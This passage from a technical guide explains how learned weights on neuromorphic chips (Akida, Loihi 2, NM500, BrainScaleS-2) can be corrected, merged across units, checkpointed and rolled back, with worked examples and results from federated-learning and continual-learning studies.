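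Replacing the neurons erases anything a unit has learned about "stop," such as its owner's accent. Keeping this and adding only the correction would be better, but 1-bit weights make that difficult, as the earlier examples showed. Every neuron in this Akida layer must also keep exactly 26 connections. A correction might move a connection from bit 5 to bit 9. If learning has already moved that connection from bit 5 to bit 20, the unit can add bit 9 but has nothing to remove at bit 5. The neuron then has 27 connections, which gives it a slight advantage over the others.

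The unit can detect this error by counting the ones in each row. The count must be 26 whatever the unit has learned, so the check works even though the developer has never seen the weights. The check would not catch a connection to the wrong bit.

Even a correct replacement can affect recognition of the words the owner added, because all the neurons compete. A new "stop" neuron could outscore the neurons for a similar word. If the unit has saved some recordings of the owner's words, it can test the fix on them before accepting it.

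Sometimes the fault is a word that one owner taught badly, perhaps with a television on in the background. Restoring a checkpoint from before that session removes the fault, as with the door camera. Teaching the word again may take more examples than the first time, because the neurons' plasticity has fallen and can't rise. If the network has a spare class, the owner can teach the word there instead, where the neurons still have full plasticity. The host then uses the new class and ignores the old one.

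### A fix to the feature extractor

The learned layer stores which of the 64 bits go with each word, so a fix to the feature extractor can ruin that layer by changing what the bits mean.

When the owner says "follow," the recording might turn on 22 bits. The best "follow" neuron connects to 16 of them, and the best neuron for another word connects to 14. If a small correction to the extractor turns off three of the 16 and turns on three other bits that neither neuron connects to, the "follow" score drops to 13. The other neuron then wins with 14, unless it also loses some of its bits.

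A newly trained extractor could be much worse, because its bits may have no relation to the old ones. Each neuron would match about 9 of the active bits (26 × 22/64) by chance, whichever word it had learned, so the network would be almost guessing. Yet the learned layer would still have the right length, the right digest and 26 ones in every row.

A better extractor can improve accuracy enough to justify an update. In *Federated Few-Shot Learning on Neuromorphic Hardware*, retraining the extractor raised a single unit's accuracy from 47.3% to 59.4%. The highest possible score was about 67%, because each unit had learned only two of the three words in the test. But the researchers trained the last layer from scratch each time, so it is unknown how much accuracy a fleet would lose after an update, when its old learned layers would be running on the new extractor.

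They also retrained the extractor on three words that were not in the test. Combining what two units had learned then gave a best accuracy of 56.2%, compared with 69.2% when they retrained the extractor on the test words. A correction aimed at the developer's own words may therefore improve accuracy less on words that owners add.

Some of the learned state in these experiments was outside the chip. The extractor produced 64 numbers, and the host turned each into a bit by comparing it with a threshold. By default, the threshold was that number's average over the unit's own training examples. A checkpoint has to include these thresholds, and a host code update that recalculates them can change the bits, just as a new extractor can.

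After a change to the extractor, the safest course is to teach the last layer again. This requires examples from an earlier stage than the part that changed. For the keyword example, the unit could keep:

- The 64 output bits for all 480 samples, which take 3,840 bytes. They are no help here because they come from the old extractor.
- The 49-by-10 grids for the 12 original recordings, which take 5,880 bytes at one byte per number. The new extractor can process these, but the unit would have to learn from 12 samples instead of 480. Keeping the grids for all 480 would take 235,200 bytes, or more than a fifth of the flash.
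- The original sound, which takes more space but still works if the fix changes how the host calculates the grids. It also means storing recordings of the owner's voice.

Reversing the fix requires both the old extractor and the old learned layer. For the keyword network, they take about 24 pages, or 96 KB. Each checkpoint header contains the extractor's digest, so the host can refuse a layer that belongs to a different extractor. Words the owner has added since the update don't work with the old extractor, so the unit has to relearn them from saved examples.

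Building a corrected extractor may also be difficult. BrainChip supports on-chip learning only for Akida 1.0 models and devices, which include the AKD1000, according to its *Global Akida workflow*. The extractor in the keyword example came from version 1.1.10 of BrainChip's model package, the last version that can train 1.0 models. By August 2026 the package had reached version 1.14.2, according to the *Changelog*. A developer who may need to retrain a 1.0 extractor years later should keep a working copy of the old tools.

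*Federated Few-Shot Learning on Neuromorphic Hardware* reports that a 2.0 extractor could not be combined with a 1.0 learning layer in one model, so the extractor ran on the Raspberry Pi's own processor and only the last layer ran on the chip. A developer can update such an extractor like any other software, but it uses much more energy. Processing 100 samples took about 500 millijoules on the Raspberry Pi, while learning on the chip took 0.75 millijoules.

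## Combining the learned weights of two Akida units

Replacing the "stop" neurons erases what owners have taught their units about that word, so a developer might prefer to combine the new neurons with the old ones, or to copy a word that one unit has learned well to the rest of the fleet. In *Federated Few-Shot Learning on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Steven Motta and Gioele Nanni tried four ways of combining learned weights on two AKD1000 chips. They were studying federated learning, in which devices share what they have learned but not their raw data. They did not send a correction or remove a fault, so any conclusion about fixes is an inference from their results.

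### Two boards and three words

An Ethernet cable connected the two boards, each a Raspberry Pi 5 with its own chip. Both boards learned "backward," board A also learned "follow," and board B also learned "forward," with 50 recordings for each word. The test used 100 recordings of each of the three words. Because each board had learned only two of them, neither could score above about 67% on its own. Guessing would give 33%.

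The boards then exchanged the weights of their last layers. With 25 neurons for each of three words and 64 inputs per neuron, each board sent 25 × 3 × 64 = 4,800 bytes. A feature extractor with 256 outputs raised this to 19,200 bytes. The pump sensor in the earlier example can download about 20 kilobytes a day, so it could receive either file within a day. Both sizes are based on one byte per weight, and packing the weights as single bits would reduce them to 600 and 2,400 bytes.

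Motta and Nanni made about 1,580 runs. They varied the number of neurons and connections, the feature extractor and how it produced bits, but every run used only two physical boards, and the main tests all used the same three words.

### Four ways to merge

A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose each neuron connects to four of eight input bits, and a 1 marks a connection. Board A's "backward" neuron is 11010010 and board B's is 10100110. Both boards also have a "follow" neuron, 11110000, which stays the same.

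One recording of "backward" produces the bit pattern 11010010, and one of "follow" produces 01110100. Each turns on three of the bits connected to the "follow" neuron, so that neuron scores 3 on both. The "backward" neuron should therefore score more than 3 on the first recording and less than 3 on the second.

| Method, with the paper's name for it | "Backward" neurons on board A afterwards | Score on "backward" | Score on "follow" |
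|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 11010010 | 4 | 2 |
| Average each weight (FedAvg) | 10000010 | 2 | 0 |
| Take the larger weight (FedMajority) | 11110110 | 4 | 4 |
| Choose by class (FedBest) | 11010010 | 4 | 2 |
| Keep all neurons (FedUnion) | 11010010 and 10100110 | 4 | 2 |

Averaging the weights gives one half wherever only one board has a connection. If one half rounds down to 0, only the connections that both boards share remain. The "backward" neuron then scores 2 on its own word and loses to "follow." Taking the larger weight instead gives the neuron six connections rather than four, so it also wins on the recording of "follow."

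When choosing by class, a board keeps its own neurons for the words it has learned and takes the other board's neurons only for the word it is missing. Keeping all neurons gives the board both versions of "backward," and the better match sets the score, so board A can also recognize the pronunciation that board B learned.

### Accuracy after merging

The first test used BrainChip's original feature extractor, with 50 neurons per word and 20 connections per neuron. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs.

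| Method | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| No merging | 47.3% | 44.4% |
| Average | 38.4% | 38.2% |
| Larger weight | 41.2% | 41.3% |
| Choose by class | 47.3% | 44.4% |
| Keep all neurons | 47.8% | 48.0% |

Averaging lowered board A's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, to only about 5 points better than guessing. Keeping all neurons clearly helped board B, but board A's gain of half a point was within the normal variation between runs.

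That small gain may hide a loss. Board A recognized about 142 of the 300 recordings before the merge and 143 after it, even though it now had neurons for "forward," which it had never learned. If it got 30 of the "forward" recordings right, it must have recognized about 29 fewer recordings of the other two words than before. The published scores combine all three words, so they don't show whether this happened. A developer would need a separate score for each word, because an owner will notice when a familiar word stops working.

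The results for choosing by class are also odd, because both boards received neurons for a missing word, yet their average scores and the spread between runs did not change at all. Either the copied neurons had almost no effect or something went wrong in the test, so these figures are weak evidence about whether copying a word to another unit is safe.

The score for keeping all neurons rose from 47.8% to 53.4% when the test used "yes," "no" and "stop," which were part of the original extractor's vocabulary. This suggested that the extractor was limiting the scores, so Motta and Nanni retrained it on "backward," "follow" and "forward" and tried 42 combinations of settings, with ten runs of each. Keeping all neurons averaged 60.1%, compared with 56.6% for choosing by class, 52.8% for the larger weight and 47.3% for averaging. It was the best method in 284 of the 420 runs.

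The paper's highest scores come from choosing, for each run, whichever of the four methods did best on the test recordings. A developer could not do this in the field, where there are no labeled recordings for comparing the methods. Across the 42 settings, a board on its own averaged about 57.5%, and the best of the four methods about 63.5%. Keeping all neurons every time gains only 2.6 of these 6 points.

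The best-of-four score rose from 69.2% with 64 outputs to 77.0% with the wider extractor. A single board improved much less, from 61.0% to 63.4%. The paper's explanation is that neurons with more inputs to choose from overlap less, so each board has more to learn from the other. But a single board can't score much above 67% with any extractor, so it had little room to improve. The test doesn't separate these two explanations.

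It is also hard to tell from these scores how much the chip itself contributed. The extractor and the extra step that widened its output both ran on the Raspberry Pi. An ordinary program that compared each new recording with stored examples from both boards reached 76.1% without using the chip. However, it had to pool the examples, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

### Learning again after a merge

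A unit in the field would keep learning after it received merged weights. To test this, Motta and Nanni put the merged weights back on both boards, let the boards learn again and repeated the process for five rounds. When they put back all the neurons, accuracy stayed about the same, at 66.8% in the first round and 67.4% in the fifth. When they put back averaged weights, it fell from 66.6% to 60.3%. First-round accuracy was similar in both versions because the boards had not yet learned from merged weights.

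The decline was steeper with the original extractor. Even the network that kept all its neurons fell from 47.8% to about 36% when the boards restarted from averaged weights each time. More learning did not undo the damage, although further training had repaired a failed sum in the language-model experiment described earlier. A developer who sent out a bad average therefore could not count on the units to recover by themselves.

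### Why averaging damages one-bit weights

The paper compares averaging two neurons to averaging two faces, which gives a blurred picture. That comparison suits weights that can take many values, but a one-bit weight has no intermediate value, so the connection is either kept or removed.

In the first test, each neuron had 20 connections to 64 inputs. Two unrelated neurons would share about six connections by chance (20 × 20/64). If one half rounds down, averaging would leave about six connections, while taking the larger weight would leave about 34. The scores suggest that one half did round down, because if it had rounded up, the two methods would have produced identical weights.

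Only the "backward" neurons were averaged, because the boards had no second version of "follow" or "forward." Those words' neurons kept all 20 connections. If about half the input bits are on, each scores about 10 by chance, while an averaged "backward" neuron can't score more than 6. The merged network would then almost never answer "backward." Neurons that have learned the same word probably share more than six connections, so the real imbalance would be smaller. This imbalance is still why Akida's rule that every neuron has the same number of connections matters. Both averaging and taking the larger weight break that rule.

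Averaging should do less damage when neurons have more connections. With 40 connections each, two unrelated neurons share about 25 of them. This may explain why averaging scored 61.1% in a later test of three settings, about the same as a single board in the best settings. Keeping all neurons still scored higher, at 65.4%.

The two boards' neurons may also have been in different orders, as described earlier for separately trained networks. BrainChip's keyword example starts the last layer with random weights, and the boards in the merging experiment built new layers for each run. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that networks trained from a common starting point mostly avoid this problem because each neuron tends to keep its original role.

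The base model gives a fleet such a starting point, at least for the words it shipped with. This would help, but averaging one-bit weights would still lose whatever only one unit had learned. Suppose a "stop" neuron ships with 20 connections, and two units each move two different ones. Both units still share 16 of the original connections. The average keeps those 16 and drops all four new ones. With more precise weights, half of each change would remain.

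### Averaging that worked on Loihi

Averaging has worked on another neuromorphic chip. In *One-Shot Federated Learning with Neuromorphic Processors*, Stewart and Gu (2020) averaged weights learned on Intel's Loihi, and accuracy rose. Their work predates Motta and Nanni's, whose paper suggests that it was the first to try federated learning on physical neuromorphic hardware. Motta and Nanni may still have been the first to do it with weights learned by STDP.

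Stewart and Gu trained a network offline to recognize six hand gestures from a camera. Five copies of it then learned five new gestures on the chip, from one example of each. After every round of learning, a server averaged the weights of the last layer, rounded them to values Loihi could store and sent them back. The copies scored between 54.4% and 76% after learning alone, and between 81% and 88% after eight rounds of learning and averaging.

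Some of this gain came from the additional rounds of learning. Stewart and Gu did not publish scores for copies that learned for eight rounds without averaging, so the size of the benefit from averaging is unknown. But averaging clearly did not ruin these networks the way it ruined those on Akida.

Several differences could explain this. Loihi's weights had 8 bits, so the average of 100 and 40 could be stored as 70. All five copies started from the same weights and learned the same gestures. Their learning rule also used the network's errors, so the next round could correct mistakes that averaging had introduced. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so a developer should test averaging with the product's own chip and learning rule instead of relying on results from a different chip or rule.

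### A fix that adds neurons

Given these results, sending whole neurons to an Akida unit seems better than blending new weights into old ones. If a unit fails to recognize some pronunciations of "stop," the developer can add neurons that match them without changing the neurons already learned. Installing the same neurons twice wastes memory but, unlike applying a delta update twice, does not change the unit's answers.

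Adding neurons is also easier to reverse than averaging weights. If an averaged weight is 0, the old weight could have been 0 or 1, so the unit needs a checkpoint to restore it. Added neurons can be deleted or ignored. But if the unit has kept learning since they were added, deleting them can also remove some of that later learning. According to BrainChip's *Tips to set Akida edge learning parameters*, only one neuron can learn from each example, so an added neuron may learn from examples that would otherwise have changed an old one.

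But adding neurons does not remove a fault. Suppose a faulty "stop" neuron scores 18 when the owner says "top," and the best "top" neuron scores 16. More "stop" neurons can't help, because the faulty one still scores 18. A new "top" neuron that scores 19 would correct the result for this recording, but the faulty neuron could still win on others. The developer has to replace or delete the faulty neuron, and what it had learned is lost.

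The neurons also accumulate. BrainChip requires the layer to have the same number of neurons for every class when it learns from labeled examples. In the keyword network with 36 classes, increasing "stop" from 15 neurons to 30 would therefore require 30 for every other class too. Even with packed weights, the layer would grow from 4,320 to 8,640 bytes, though only 15 of the added neurons would be useful. Putting those 15 in a spare class and having the host report both classes as "stop" would take only 120 bytes.

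Merging many units would need more memory. If ten units each have 50 neurons per word, keeping all the neurons gives 500 per word. For 33 classes, the packed weights would grow from 13,200 to 132,000 bytes, too much to fit in the 18 flash pages set aside for all the checkpoints in the earlier example. BrainChip tested layers of different sizes, though it trained each one on a single set of recordings instead of merging units. Going from 50 to 500 neurons per word raised accuracy from 92.1% to 92.5% and increased computing time by about 28%. Accuracy stopped improving at about 300 neurons per word.

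Merging more than two units may not improve accuracy. Motta and Nanni simulated four units by running two pairs on the same boards, one after the other, and merging all four sets of weights. With all neurons kept, accuracy was 64.9%, about the same as the 65.4% with two units. But each simulated unit had only 25 recordings per word instead of 50, so the test doesn't show how accurate four fully trained units would be.

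One way to limit the growth is to merge only neurons that are nearly the same. In *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging*, Wang, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) pair the most similar neurons from different networks and average each pair. A neuron without a close match becomes a new one. The merged network is at least as large as the largest original and no larger than all of them together. This worked well on simple networks, but matching every layer in turn failed on a deeper one, so they retrained the later layers after matching each earlier one. Akida avoids that difficulty because it learns in only one layer. A host could compare the neurons for each word by counting the connections they share, then keep one neuron from each close pair instead of averaging them, but nobody has tested this on Akida.

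Copying the weights may not be enough, whichever neurons the host keeps. The boards in the merging experiment exchanged only weights, but each Akida neuron also has a learning threshold, and BrainChip's code counts a neuron as having learned only if this value is above zero. If a neuron is copied with its weights but a learning threshold of zero, the chip might treat it as unused, and the next example could overwrite it. The host also uses separate thresholds to produce bits, and in the first test each board calculated its own. An output of 12 becomes a 1 on a board with a threshold of 10 and a 0 on a board with a threshold of 15, so a copied neuron can receive different bits from the same sound. A fleet that shares neurons should therefore use one fixed set of bit thresholds, which the developer ships with the extractor.

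## Knowledge stored in separate neurons: continual learning on Intel's Loihi 2

On Akida, keeping whole neurons worked better than blending their weights. For Intel's research chip Loihi 2, Hajizada and colleagues built a network from the prototype neurons described earlier. It keeps everything it learns in separate neurons from the start, so a developer could try to repair its memory one neuron at a time. The researchers measured how well the network learns but did not test repairs, so the repairs below are inferences from its design.

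### Matching an input and recruiting a neuron

A feature extractor on the host computer turns each picture into a list of 1,280 numbers, which the host scales so that their squares add up to 1. Each prototype neuron holds a list of the same kind in its weights. The neuron multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The result, y, is 1 for an identical picture and 0 for one that shares no features.

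The best match wins by firing first. Each neuron starts at its own y and gains a fixed amount at every time step until it reaches the firing threshold, and the first spike silences the other neurons. In one test the gain was about 0.024 per step and the threshold about 0.97, so a neuron with a y of 0.92 would fire at step 3, while neurons with 0.80 and 0.79 would both fire at step 8. The host settles such ties by a majority vote on the neurons' labels, or at random if the vote is equal.

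If no neuron fires within 11 steps, which here means that every neuron's y is below 0.71, the network treats the input as new. A control neuron stores the number of the next free prototype neuron. It makes that neuron copy the input into its weights, then raises the number by one. The host adds the object's name to a table of labels.

On the chip, the network also adds a new neuron for an input when it gets the answer wrong. The new neuron competes with the old one, which keeps its weights, so the network never removes its own mistakes.

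### Learning after recruitment

The full learning rule, which runs only in simulation, also changes the winner's weights by the α(x − wy) described earlier, where α is 1/g. The score g rises by 0.5 after a correct answer and falls by 0.5 after a wrong one, but never below 1. The first three correct answers lower α from 1 to 0.67, 0.5 and 0.4, and α reaches 0.05 after 38 correct answers. Unlike the plasticity of an Akida neuron, α can rise again after mistakes.

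The −wy term keeps the stored list close to length 1. Suppose w is (1, 0), x is (0.8, 0.6) and α is 0.1. Adding αx alone gives (1.08, 0.06), which is 8% too long, while the full rule gives (1, 0.06), which is only 0.2% over. This correction uses only what each synapse already has, whereas rescaling the weights exactly would require collecting them all to compute their length.

After a wrong answer, the rule moves the neuron away from the input, but the paper's two versions use different formulas for this. With y = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the 2025 formula lowers the neuron's match with that input to 0.764. The formula in the October 2026 revision lowers it to 0.636, below the 0.71 needed to respond. A software update that switched between these formulas would not change any stored weights, but the units would learn differently from then on.

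### Accuracy, speed and energy

The tests used OpenLORIS, a set of videos of 121 household objects in 40 categories. The network saw 60 frames from each clip, once and in order. The table shows its final accuracy, averaged over three runs, after 1 and 25 clips per category.

| Method | 1 clip | 25 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype neurons on Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% |
| Original prototype method on a GPU | 57.0% | 93.0% |
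| Replay, which relearns from 800 stored samples | 55.1% | 91.6% |
| SLDA, which also tracks how features vary together | 54.4% | 95.7% |
| One average per category | 53.1% | 84.5% |

Most of the gap between the first two rows comes from a lower matching threshold, which Hajizada and colleagues chose so that the network would use fewer neurons. At the original threshold, a network whose neurons never change after recruitment was about as accurate but needed about twice as many neurons.

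Learning from one input took Loihi 2 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules. SLDA on a small Nvidia GPU took 23.2 milliseconds and 281 millijoules, hence the paper's headline figures of 70 times faster and 5,600 times more energy-efficient. But that version of SLDA inverted a large matrix for every input. The paper's 2026 revision avoids this step, which cuts SLDA's time to 2.15 milliseconds and makes Loihi 2 about 6.5 times faster. Loihi 2 still uses over 500 times less energy, excluding each device's idle power.

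These figures also leave out the feature extractor, which ran on a separate GPU, and communication with the host. The energy figure is for a network with room for 300 prototypes, while an emulation of the 25-clip test needed about 1,300. Reaching 90% accuracy should therefore take more energy than the published figure. It may also take more than one chip, because 1,300 prototypes would need about 163 cores at the smaller network's density of eight per core, and Loihi 2 has 128.

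### Deleting, relabeling or weakening a neuron

If a neuron stores a good example under the wrong label, the host only has to change one entry in its label table. This leaves the chip untouched, and restoring the old label undoes the fix.

To delete a neuron, the host can set its weights to zero so that it never fires. The host can't just ignore the neuron's output, as it could for added words on Akida, because on Loihi 2 the neuron's spike keeps the others from firing. The network will not reuse the deleted neuron's slot on its own, so the host can either accept the lost capacity or move the most recently recruited neuron and its label into the slot and lower the next free number by one.

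Adding a neuron means writing its 1,280 weights into the next free place, storing its label and increasing the neuron count by one. At one byte per weight, the pump sensor in the earlier example could download 15 such neurons a day.

The host can also weaken a neuron without deleting it. Multiplying its weights by 0.9 lowers a match of 0.80 to 0.72, so a neighbor with a match of 0.75 would win instead. This scaling is imprecise on the chip because a typical weight is only about 5 steps above zero, and 4.5 has to round to 4 or 5. Under the full rule, later learning would also bring the weights back toward their normal length.

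A small example shows how deleting a neuron affects nearby inputs. With only two features, each input can be drawn as an arrow on a page, and the match between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. One neuron, labeled "mug," points to 10°, and another, labeled "bowl," points to 110°. A third, at 50°, stores a mug but is mislabeled "kettle." It is the best match for every input from 30° to 80°.

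| Input | Match with "mug" | Match with "kettle" | Match with "bowl" | Answer after deleting "kettle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35° | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.26 | Mug |
| 50° | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Mug |
| 60° | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.64 | None; recruits a new neuron |
| 75° | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.82 | Bowl |

If all four inputs are mugs, deletion corrects only the first two. The mug at 75° changes from one wrong answer to another. At 60° neither neighbor reaches 0.71, so the network recruits a new neuron. The fault returns if the owner repeats the labeling mistake. Changing the label from "kettle" to "mug" corrects all four. Deletion makes more sense when the stored example is useless, such as a picture of a hand covering the camera.

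The result also depends on the threshold, which was 0.51 in the 25-clip test. At that value, both neighbors would accept the input at 60°, and because they match it equally well, the host would pick "mug" or "bowl" at random.

A real fault may also involve several neurons. The emulated network used about four neurons per category after one clip and about 33 after 25 clips. Since the network recruits another neuron after each wrong answer, a single session with bad labels could create many faulty neurons.

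### Finding the same fault on different units

The network numbers its neurons in the order it recruits them, so the same neuron number can represent a mug on one device and a kettle on another. The numbers can differ even if two owners show the same objects in the same order, because one video of a mug might require three neurons and another five.

Neurons in the base model are easier to find. They start with the same numbers on every unit, and their weights never change on the chip. The developer can therefore address them by number and check each one's digest before replacing it, as long as no host has moved neurons to fill gaps.

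A fix has to search by content to find neurons that the unit has learned. The developer could send an example of the faulty pattern, a minimum match score and a label. In the two-feature example, a search for 50° with a minimum of 0.9 finds only the faulty neuron. A minimum of 0.75 also finds the good "mug" neuron, which matches at 0.77, unless the search is limited to neurons labeled "kettle." The example must come from the same version of the feature extractor that the unit uses.

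If the developer has never seen the object, the owner can show it to the camera while learning is off. The neuron that fires is the one to correct.

### Rolling back and saving the memory

Because stored neurons never change on the chip, a unit can undo recent learning without a full checkpoint. If the next free neuron was number 120 on Monday and is number 150 now, clearing neurons 120 to 149 and setting the next free number back to 120 restores Monday's memory exactly, provided the host has not edited or moved any neurons since. The host only has to record the next free number each day. This would not work with the full learning rule, which also changes older neurons.

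A unit still needs saved copies to survive a power cut or reverse an edit. At one byte per weight, 300 prototypes take 384,000 bytes and 1,300 take about 1.7 MB. The microcontroller in the Akida example, with 1 MB of flash, can hold two copies of the smaller memory but not one of the larger. On the chip, however, the device has to save each new neuron only once.

The weights are not enough to restore the network.

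| What else to save | Where it is | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Host | Neurons respond, but the host can't name the object |
| Next free number | Control neuron | A new object can go into a neuron already in use |
| Scores and learning rates | Prototype neurons, full rule only | Settled neurons change too quickly |
| Traces, timers and pending feedback | Neurons and synapses | An interrupted input can teach the wrong thing |
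| Thresholds and waiting time | Network settings | The network recruits too many neurons or too few |
| State of the random-number generators | Host and learning software | Ties and rounding can turn out differently |

The next free neuron number is easy to overlook when restoring weights. If a restart sets it to 0 while neurons 0 to 149 hold restored weights, the next new object goes into neuron 0 and mixes with the example already there. The host then labels the mixture with the new object's name.

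If the device waits until it has finished processing an input, it doesn't have to save the traces and pending feedback. The traces in this network last only until the next input replaces them. In networks that use STDP, a trace can carry over from earlier spikes, so it may still be needed.

As on Akida, a unit given a new feature extractor would have to relearn from saved examples. *Continual Learning for Autonomous Robots* (2024) introduced a prototype method that stores no past examples, because robots have limited memory, so the unit would have to save some pictures separately.

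### What Intel's software allows

Intel's Lava software lets a host pause a network, read or change its variables, and then resume it. Intel's *Execution* (2021) demonstrates this with one simulated neuron. A network keeps its state when paused but not when stopped, so an update script that stops the network before saving its state would lose whatever the network had learned since the last checkpoint.

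The release notes for Lava (2023) list access to variables on Loihi cores from version 0.4.0, to synaptic weights from 0.5.0 and to learning-rule parameters from 0.7.0. This access would allow most of the repairs described here, but it is unclear from the notes whether every function works on the physical chip with synapses that learn. Running Lava on Loihi 2 also requires an extension that Intel provides to members of its research community, so a company could not simply build a product on Lava.

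Lava can also save a network to disk. Intel (2024) describes this as saving compiled processes, so the file may contain only the network as the developer built it, without what it has learned since. A developer can check by teaching the network something, saving it and loading it again. Reading out each variable during a pause is more cautious.

One part of a network can also change another part's variables while both are running. Intel (2021) shows this on an ordinary processor, but the Lava documentation calls such access "potentially unsafe." For example, a fix could change a neuron's weights after the neuron has matched an input but before it learns from that input.

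### Editing neurons on the NM500

The NM500 is a 576-neuron chip that the Korean company nepes makes under license, according to General Vision's *NM500 Manual*. Its neurons also store examples. nepes' *NM500 Software Development Guide* (2019) describes ready-made functions that read one neuron or all of them, write them back, and save them to a file or load them from one.

Each neuron stores up to 256 numbers, a category, and an influence field, which is the distance within which it responds. Suppose a neuron stores (10, 10, 10) and the input is (14, 18, 12). If distance is the sum of the differences, the input is 4 + 8 + 2 = 14 away. A neuron with an influence field of 30 responds, but one with a field of 12 does not. Shrinking the field therefore gives the developer a more direct way to weaken a neuron than scaling weights on Loihi 2. The category is also stored on the chip, so to relabel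 a neuron, the developer changes its record and writes it back.

The guide lists no function for deleting a single neuron, but the host can delete one by reading all the neurons, clearing the chip and writing back the others. The *NM500 Manual* gives 4.27 milliseconds for saving or restoring all 576 neurons, so the chip's part of this takes under 10 milliseconds. If the power fails after the host clears the chip, the unit needs a copy in flash to recover. The host could instead move the faulty neuron to an unused context, a group of neurons that the host can switch on or off, and could reverse the fix by moving the neuron back.

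Two functions clear the chip. "Forget" is faster, but it only marks the neurons as free and leaves their contents in memory. "Reset" erases the contents too, so it is the better choice if an owner asks for personal data to be removed.

A complete checkpoint needs the maximum influence field, which affects how broadly new neurons respond, and the choice between the chip's two ways of classifying inputs. The saved neuron records include neither. The function that reports the total number of neurons initializes the chip to count them, and nepes warns against calling it during learning or recognition. If a self-test after an update called this function once the saved neurons were loaded, it could erase them.

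## Analog chips on which the same weights behave differently

On Akida, Loihi 2 and the NM500, a weight copied correctly from one unit to another has the same effect on both, because these chips calculate digitally. Analog chips calculate with voltages and currents. Mixed-signal chips combine the two, usually with analog neurons that exchange digital spikes. On both analog and mixed-signal chips, the same weight can have different effects on different units, because its effect depends on the transistors that implement it and no two transistors are exactly alike.

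Small differences matter because a transistor can amplify them. In the circuit that Jin and Chaffey (2026), in *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, designed for on-chip learning, the current through a transistor is

I = I_S·exp((V_G − V_S)/nU_T)

I_S is a constant of the transistor, V_G − V_S is the voltage that controls it, and nU_T is about 39 millivolts at room temperature. A manufacturing error equivalent to adding 5 millivolts to the control voltage multiplies the current by exp(5/39), or about 1.14. If this transistor sets a neuron's gain (the strength of its response to a given input), the neuron responds 14% too strongly whatever its weights are.

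Jin and Chaffey trained a small network in software to tell three species of iris apart, then copied its weights into simulated circuits with random errors of this kind. With errors of about 1.3 millivolts, which are normal for these transistors, the network classified 93.3% of the test flowers correctly. With errors of 5 millivolts, a level chosen to represent smaller transistors, median accuracy fell to 76.7% and the worst circuit scored 53%. Further training on the circuits raised the accuracy of the four worst from 53–63% to 88–96%. The test set had only 30 flowers, so each flower accounted for 3.3 percentage points, but the improvement was much larger than that.

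In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) call this situation "mortal computation," because what a network has learned is tied to one piece of hardware and doesn't outlive it. They conclude that developers have to train, or at least fine-tune, a network on the system that will run it.

### Calibrating each unit

A developer can measure and correct some of these differences. BrainScaleS-2, a mixed-signal research chip from Heidelberg University, has adjustable settings for each neuron. To set how fast a neuron's voltage leaks away, the calibration software disturbs the neuron, records how quickly the voltage returns to rest, adjusts a current and repeats the test. *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (Müller, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) reports that a full neuron calibration takes a few minutes from a host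 computer, or about half a minute on the chip's own processors. The host can save the result and reuse it, but only on the same chip.

Some chips don't let developers calibrate each neuron separately. On DYNAP-SE, a mixed-signal chip, the neurons in a core share their leak and timing settings, so correcting one neuron changes the others. Calibration also leaves some error. On a BrainScaleS-2 prototype, it brought the neurons' time constants to within 5% of their targets.

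### One fix on two synapses

Suppose the effect of an input spike is the synapse's weight multiplied by its gain. Unit A has a gain of 1.2 and unit B a gain of 0.8. Both have learned to produce an effect of 0.48, so A's weight is 0.40 and B's is 0.60. With the threshold of 1 and leak of 0.9 from the earlier examples, both neurons fire on the third spike in a row.

The developer wants the units to fire on the second. On a simulated chip with a gain of 1, adding 0.05 to the weight is just enough, so the developer sends +0.05 to every unit.

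| What the unit does | Unit A: weight, effect, fires on | Unit B: weight, effect, fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40, 0.48, third spike | 0.60, 0.48, third spike |
| Adds 0.05 | 0.45, 0.54, second spike | 0.65, 0.52, third spike |
| Copies A's corrected weight | 0.45, 0.54, second spike | 0.45, 0.36, fourth spike |
| Adds 0.01 at a time until the neuron fires on the second spike | 0.44, 0.528, second spike | 0.66, 0.528, second spike |

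The fix works on A but doesn't help B, although both units stored the correct number. Copying A's weight to B makes B worse. The last method works on both because the developer sends the desired behavior and each unit finds its own weight.

### Learned weights that fit one chip

In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on a BrainScaleS-2 prototype with 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses. Each synapse stores its weight as an exact 6-bit number, but an analog circuit turns that number into a current. The chip learned a simple version of the video game Pong, with each neuron representing a position the paddle can move to.

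The learning rule multiplied STDP by a reward, so a synapse changed according to its spike timing and how much better or worse the move was than expected. A neuron that fired too easily often won when it should not have, and the low reward that followed weakened the synapses responsible. The learned weights therefore reflected the neurons' defects as well as the game. For moves that brought no reward, the weights correlated strongly (0.76) with how much input each neuron needed before it fired.

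The researchers then turned learning off and moved each neuron's set of weights, along with the position it stood for, to a different neuron on the same chip. The share of ball positions for which the paddle was well aimed fell from 85% to 47%, averaged over 100 random rearrangements. It would not have changed on a chip with identical neurons. After another 50,000 rounds of learning, which take about 25 seconds, the share rose to 81%.

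The neurons in this test were not individually calibrated, so a calibrated chip would probably lose less. Calibration also helped learning. Networks trained from the start reached 93% with it and 80% without it. The researchers moved the settings for the neurons and the learning circuits among three chips, and the network learned successfully in every combination. A developer may therefore be able to send the same learning settings to a whole fleet, even if the learned weights don't transfer. The researchers did not copy learned weights between chips.

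On an analog unit, the d_i in w_i = w_0 + d_i therefore contains both what the unit learned from its surroundings and its compensation for defects in its own circuits. Overwriting the weights with w_1, which was the most dependable treatment on a digital chip, removes both. Averaging the weights of two units mixes corrections for two different sets of defects.

*Demonstrating Hybrid Learning in a Flexible Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2016), an earlier study of the BrainScaleS design, points out that learning can compensate for variation in a parameter only when there is a feedback loop for that parameter. The Pong reward provided such a loop, because a badly behaved neuron lost points. A device in the field needs a comparable signal.

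### Reading the weights back into software

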